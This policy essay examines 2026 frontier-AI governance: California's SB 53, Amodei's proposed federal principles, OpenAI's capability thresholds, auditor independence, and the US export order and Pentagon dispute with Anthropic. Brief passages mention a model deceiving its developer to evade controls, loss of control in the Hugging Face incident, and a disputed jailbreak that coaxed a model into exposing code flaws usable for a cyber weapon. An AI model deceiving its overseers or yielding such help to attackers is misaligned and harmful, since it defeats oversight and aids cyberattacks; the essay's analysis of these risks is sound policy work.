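*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. California trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, then checks what they claim. The report finds that many basic choices remain open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. It says California needs a stronger system of outside evaluators and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

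The break-in at Hugging Face shows why SB 53's reporting rules need improvement. Under the act, a developer that loses control of a model must report a critical incident if someone dies or is injured. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report. California might learn of such a warning sign only if the company chose to announce it.

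Companies can also treat the required documents as a formality. The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer will, if necessary, give the state one document and run the company by another. That is somewhat unfair, since a company's own policy may promise more than the law requires, but the company can be fined only for breaking the promises in the statutory framework.

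### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws, but in June 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that it was time for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and medicines. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Risk assessment. A developer would assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or starts using one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
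2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, much as examiners do in large banks.
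4. A speed limit. A company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Pacing. An agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements, and would block any model that passed a threshold without meeting them.

The power to block training is stricter than anything in the American laws or Anthropic's own recent draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft, which the company circulated in October, would have let the government block a model only over an imminent risk. Under the November principles, an agency could act before the danger was imminent. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that a "well-defined administrative process" should prevent arbitrary or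 secret decisions. That condition partly addresses Dwarkesh Patel's fear that officials would stretch a vague word like "risk" to cover models they disliked.

Amodei's speed limit is meant for a danger that does not fully exist yet. Developers already use AI to help build AI, and he worries about the point at which people are no longer involved, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement. Hot Air quotes him as putting the wait at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and reports that an agency could lengthen it substantially.

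Such a wait would change little while a new model takes many months to build. But if AI systems could build their own successors in ten days, a company with no required wait could go through 36 generations in a year. A 60-day wait before each new model could start building the next would stretch each generation to at least 70 days and limit the company to five a year. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 15 under the same assumption.

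The rule could be easy to get around, depending on its details. If it covers only models that are "significantly" better, a company could make many small improvements, and ten improvements of 5 per cent produce a model that is 63 per cent better. The law could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed the required wait. An exemption for safety and security work, which Amodei would probably include, is a harder problem because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, notes that in Anthropic's voluntary version the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. An embedded evaluator might be able to check these decisions if the company gave the evaluator full access.

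According to thezvi, AI developers that accepted evaluators have so far given them useful access, but less than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. He supports most of the principles but doubts that reports and audits will constrain developers.

The record of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei proposed in June as the model for an AI regulator, gives some grounds for that doubt. It shows that even an agency with decades of experience can come to depend on a company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

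Pacing is the least developed of the principles. Two weeks before the essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing AI meant or how a government would enforce it. Amodei proposes thresholds with matching safeguards, which is clearer than a general call to slow down. But an agency would still have to decide how much security is enough for a given ability, and nobody has worked that out.

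### Would Anthropic gain from its own proposal?

Amodei runs one of the companies that his rules would cover, and critics accuse him of trying to protect it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* gives the example of brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that no one could afford to bring a cheap generic to market. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would work the same way, because only rich, established companies could bear the burden.

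The burden of compliance depends on the revenue threshold at which the law applies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 4 per cent for one that earns $500 million, and perhaps the whole budget of a start-up. With a threshold of $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and the medium-sized company has a real but bearable disadvantage.

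Amodei replied in August that regulation by a powerful few versus AI for everyone was a false choice. On X, he called the belief that regulation always means capture "an overly simplified picture of the world". He pointed out that courts can spread power instead of concentrating it. According to Fortune (2026), he also claimed that Anthropic has backed policies that slow down frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the technology rather than the rules.

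Hot Air answers that Anthropic's draft bill defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1 per cent of what the leading companies use, so the bill could cover much smaller companies. Anthropic's June framework used the same threshold but added the conditions on revenue and research spending. Those conditions would exempt most start-ups, so the critics would have a strong case if the bill dropped them.

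Critics also disagree about what Anthropic would gain. The American Conservative argues that the company wants to entrench its lead, while a social media post reprinted by Hot Air suggests that Anthropic has fallen behind and wants its rivals to wait. A speed limit on self-improvement would most constrain the company furthest ahead in automating its research, so a confident leader has little reason to ask for one. But a power to block releases would benefit companies that sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does. Nobody can recall published weights, so a cautious agency would probably block open models more often.

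The independence of the evaluators is a more serious worry than Amodei's motives. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. It also alleges that METR, a research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even honest evaluators would come from a small pool of experts who often change employers. One author of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI. A state could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

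David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to any such agency. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. A deadline like the one in the 1938 drug law would shorten the wait. Amodei proposes to deal with Chinese competition by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stopping Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and guarding American weights and algorithms better. These measures may preserve an American lead, but they cannot make Chinese developers take precautions.

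In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause its research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar would go further than either and permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

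### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report by the Greek technology site InfoCom, explains their reasoning that even a system that tried to do what people wanted could slip out of their control if it became much more capable than they could understand. Each time a company's models were about to pass an agreed threshold, the company would therefore have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was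 doing.

OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model consistently gives the actual next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower scores. A set of exam questions stops being useful once models answer them all correctly, a problem perplexity avoids.

But companies divide text into tokens differently, and this changes a model's perplexity. Suppose two models each give the same word a probability of one in sixteen. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, though it predicted the word no better. Regulators could correct for this by measuring performance per letter instead of per token.

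Perplexity has other faults that are harder to correct. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot check the scores OpenAI has published, because those scores come from the company's own code. And perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could become much better at attacking computers while its score hardly changed. A regulator would still need separate tests for dangerous abilities.

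The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI has been vague about this before. In its June 2026 blueprint, it wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, to evaluate the most capable ones and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", according to a summary quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI also asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint described this override in much more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that would have to replace the state laws.

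OpenAI has since endorsed the third-party reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Unlike Amodei, it still has not said publicly that the government should be able to stop a company from training a model. Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that most state laws could exceed. If Congress overrode the state laws and created only a weak federal regulator, the public could have less protection than it has now.

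### Regulating companies, uses or auditors instead

Some scholars think the law should regulate the companies that build models rather than the models themselves, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to do so. A regulator would examine a company's security, its internal controls and how it uses AI in its own research. Such rules should stay useful longer than a limit on compute, because they would not need to change each time developers changed how they trained a model. They would also cover internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. SB 53 already moves in this direction, since its heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and concern how it manages risk.

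Company-level rules can miss a small firm with an unusually efficient method. They also become harder to apply if a developer splits into several businesses, which is why SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies together. A well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so company inspectors would also have to test models.

Another approach is to regulate what people do with AI, for example in hiring, lending or medicine. This leaves developers free to experiment and applies the rule where the harm would occur. It works well where a known user makes a decision about a known person. The Carnegie proposal warns that such rules can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, and cites the EU AI Act and the American state bills that copied it. A hospital, a bank and a school would each have to show that the same model was safe for them, though none built it. Rules on use are also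 little help against a criminal, who will ignore them, or an AI agent that acts without being asked.

California is trying a third approach, in which private organisations do the checking under state supervision. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for approving independent bodies that assess AI risks, but it does not require developers to hire one (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, 2026). AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors, who must be independent and keep records. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law.

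Private assessors can hire experts faster than a government and update their tests without waiting for a legislature. But if developers choose their own assessors, the assessors have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest rating later failed. A state can withdraw an assessor's approval, but detecting leniency requires some of the expertise the state was trying to do without.

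Supporters of private governance have also suggested rewarding companies that obtain a certificate. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified companies a defence against some injury lawsuits. That would encourage developers to take part, but if an assessor missed a danger, the victims might lose their claim. Amodei opposes this kind of exchange. He says a developer that complies with AI safety laws should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

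## State control without a statute

A developer can read California's or the EU's law and work out in advance whether it applies and what it requires. In June 2026 the US government had no such law to rely on when it took two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market. It used export controls, which exist mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from hostile countries. Earlier that year the Pentagon had used laws against sabotaged equipment to exclude Anthropic from defence work.

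### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence from his department. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

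Exporters can usually check published rules to see whether a product needs a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also tell one company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence, and the requirement starts at once. The bureau does not have to publish a draft and invite comments first, as agencies normally do before they make a rule. It has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

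An export can take place entirely inside the United States. If an American engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian colleague who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lawyers call it a deemed export, and this rule is how an export order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

Because Anthropic could not reliably identify its foreign users, it shut both models off within hours for everyone, Americans included.

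### Can using a model be an export?

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

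The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that much depends on what exactly the government was controlling.

The model's weights are the easiest case because they are clearly technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers best able to fix the problem. A model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. It is much less clear that someone abroad who queries a model on an American server has received an export.

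In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau itself had treated remote use of software as outside export law as long as the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access within the law. The bill is fairly weak evidence that existing law did not already cover remote access, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The bureau's opinions are stronger evidence because companies had relied on them for years.

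The order was also much broader than the danger Lutnick cited. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner, including a nurse in Britain. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but find no precedent for a licence requirement this broad.

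Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reaches a similar view. The bureau sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, but had never sent one this broad. In May 2025, the administration announced that it would rescind President Biden's published export rule on AI, which covered model weights, because the rule would burden companies. A year later, the administration imposed a broader restriction on one company by private letter.

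Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the order on the day Mayer Brown published its account of the suit, so there was little left for a judge to block.

### The disputed evidence

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that made a cyber weapon operable. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

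Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few simple, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually.

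These accounts are partly compatible. Someone who asks a model to repair code also learns where the code is weak, so a model that refuses to find flaws but will fix them has a gap in its safeguards. The gap matters only if the model gives attackers more help than they could get elsewhere. Comparing it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same code could have answered much of that question, but Lutnick did not say what evidence he relied on.

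His silence encouraged suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But in the same month the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), he wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Fable remained unavailable until he withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June.

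Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. He had thus used an order about two models to obtain commitments that also covered future ones.

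In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau. According to S&P Global (2026), he told them that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no review was required. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, assesses such risks.

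Allowing one sale abroad takes more review than shutting off a model worldwide, because the government can withdraw a ban but cannot recover technology that has left the country. That reasoning suits a shipment of chips better than a product with hundreds of millions of users, where even a short ban does a lot of damage. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

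### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was over how the military could use a model it already had. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department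 move to another supplier.

The department objected mainly to giving a supplier a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company for permission if they needed an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for someone in San Francisco to answer. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

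On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the two limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

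### Two statutes, two rulings

Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

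Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military, which made little sense if its product was dangerous. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the wording of the statutes.

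| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit |
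| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously", should cover only deceptive or subversive acts.

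Her reading seems the better one. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reading, a software supplier could count as a risk because it can send updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. The majority could reply that the defence secretary must still find an exclusion necessary, and that the exclusion covers only the department's own purchases and its contractors' work for it. But those limits protect suppliers only if judges examine the secretary's findings closely.

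The rulings are harder to reconcile on why officials acted. Lin found that they wanted to punish a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that they acted because of a contract dispute, and noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Both had some evidence, since Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and demanded unrestricted access in the same post.

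Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but do not let it ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

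### Overseeing a company and directing it

The Pentagon dispute helps show where oversight stops. A government may decline to buy a product, and Lin said the department was free to choose its supplier. A government may also forbid a company to sell something dangerous, as Commerce claimed to be doing in June. Neither power forces a company to build or supply something. Using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened, would have done that. So would using "the Full Power of the Presidency", as Trump warned he would if Anthropic did not help while agencies stopped using its products.

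A severe enough penalty for refusing can have the same effect as an order. When the department stops buying Claude, Anthropic loses a customer. If Hegseth had been able to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, the company might also have lost the cloud providers that run its models, since the biggest of them work for the military. Anthropic could still have refused his terms, but it might not have survived. One test for such a penalty is whether the government treats a company that refuses its terms worse than one that never bid for the contract.

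The two disputes also put Anthropic in an awkward position. Commerce restricted Fable because its refusals seemed too weak. The D.C. Circuit then upheld the Pentagon's ban partly because Anthropic trains refusals into its models. The government can reasonably want a public chatbot to refuse more than a military system does. But neither export law nor procurement law specifies which refusals the state requires and which it may punish, because Congress wrote neither with refusals in mind.

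### Voluntary promises with a threat behind them

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. Developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and agree on which partners should receive it early. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. The scheme is still voluntary in law, but a developer that saw what happened to Fable may not feel free to decline.

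The same doubt applies to the White House Accord that six companies signed in September. In October the White House and several leading developers added a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves important questions open.

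According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, these agreements have added to the companies' responsibilities but have not defined the government's. They do not make clear which agency decides whether a company has kept its promises, or what counts as breaking them. The essay also reports that Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo and is now vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

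Cato calls this jawboning, meaning that officials use threats to get what they have no legal power to demand. No one has shown that officials used export controls to enforce either agreement. Still, a company that left the accord would have to guess at the consequences, whereas a statutory fine would have an upper limit.

Self-regulation can work when a public authority stands behind it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) discusses the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a similar body for AI. But the Authority enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI accord has no such laws to enforce and no agency supervising it.

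### Regulation by the president

Ramzanali and Lenhart report that two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, call such actions "presidential regulation". Meyer and Sitaraman consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

The June order best fits the criticism about transparency, because other developers could not read it to learn what to avoid. Accountability is more debatable. Voters can remove a president more directly than they can remove agency staff, so a decision by the president's team might be more accountable than an agency's. But voters first have to know what the team decided and why, and Kessler explained the order only after it had ended, at a hearing about his budget.

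Published rules can also be reversed quickly. The Biden administration issued its AI export rule in January 2025, and four months later the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A statute would be harder to reverse. It could also require every developer with a comparable model to meet the same test, which an is-informed letter to one company cannot do.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object more broadly to using laws written for other purposes. They compare the practice to the quick fixes that programmers add to meet a deadline, each of which makes the next change harder. They call the result regulatory debt, and want Congress to create an expert agency instead. Until it does, though, a government without a makeshift power may in practice have no power to act. No American state could have taken Fable off the market in June, even if the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks claimed.

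### The free-speech objection

Cato's deeper worry is about speech, because people use AI to write, argue and learn, and no statute confines the executive's powers over AI to risky uses such as cyberattacks. A president who disliked a model's political slant could have it withdrawn by calling it dangerous or its maker uncooperative. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission already intends to act against AI companies whose ideological bias it considers deceptive.

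The Pentagon case offers the objection some support, because Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for what it said. But she protected the company's own criticism of the government, not Claude's answers. A court might protect a working attack on a hospital's network much less than an essay on immigration, even if the same model wrote both. The objection is therefore strongest against unlimited powers. A law confined to tested abilities in areas such as hacking would give officials less room to punish opinions. The panel in Bernstein's encryption case raised a similar objection to licensing rules that gave officials too much discretion.

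Companies can challenge the government in court, despite Cato's claim that they have no way to do so. Anthropic sued twice over the Pentagon's actions and won once. Export controls are harder to challenge because the 2018 act exempts them from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies, but a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### When speed and secrecy are necessary

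The best reply to these critics is that some dangers do not allow time for an open procedure. If a jailbreak turned a public model into a weapon, attackers would learn from a draft rule what to try, and they would have months to try it while the public commented. Judges also have less access to intelligence than officials do. In the Pentagon case, government lawyers argued that courts should defer most to predictions about national security, according to Law & Crime. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the ban, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

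The argument justifies letting officials act before they explain, but only if they do explain later. They can usually disclose the legal basis for an order and the standard a company has to meet, even if the details of a jailbreak have to stay secret. A judge can review sensitive evidence in private.

Officials can also claim urgency when there is little. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Lin found that the department had not shown an urgent need to act before giving Anthropic a hearing. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had to act quickly and thought a chance to object afterwards was enough.

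In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. Congress could put the same limit on emergency orders against AI models. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to justify his order to a judge by 26 June, the day he began to relax it.
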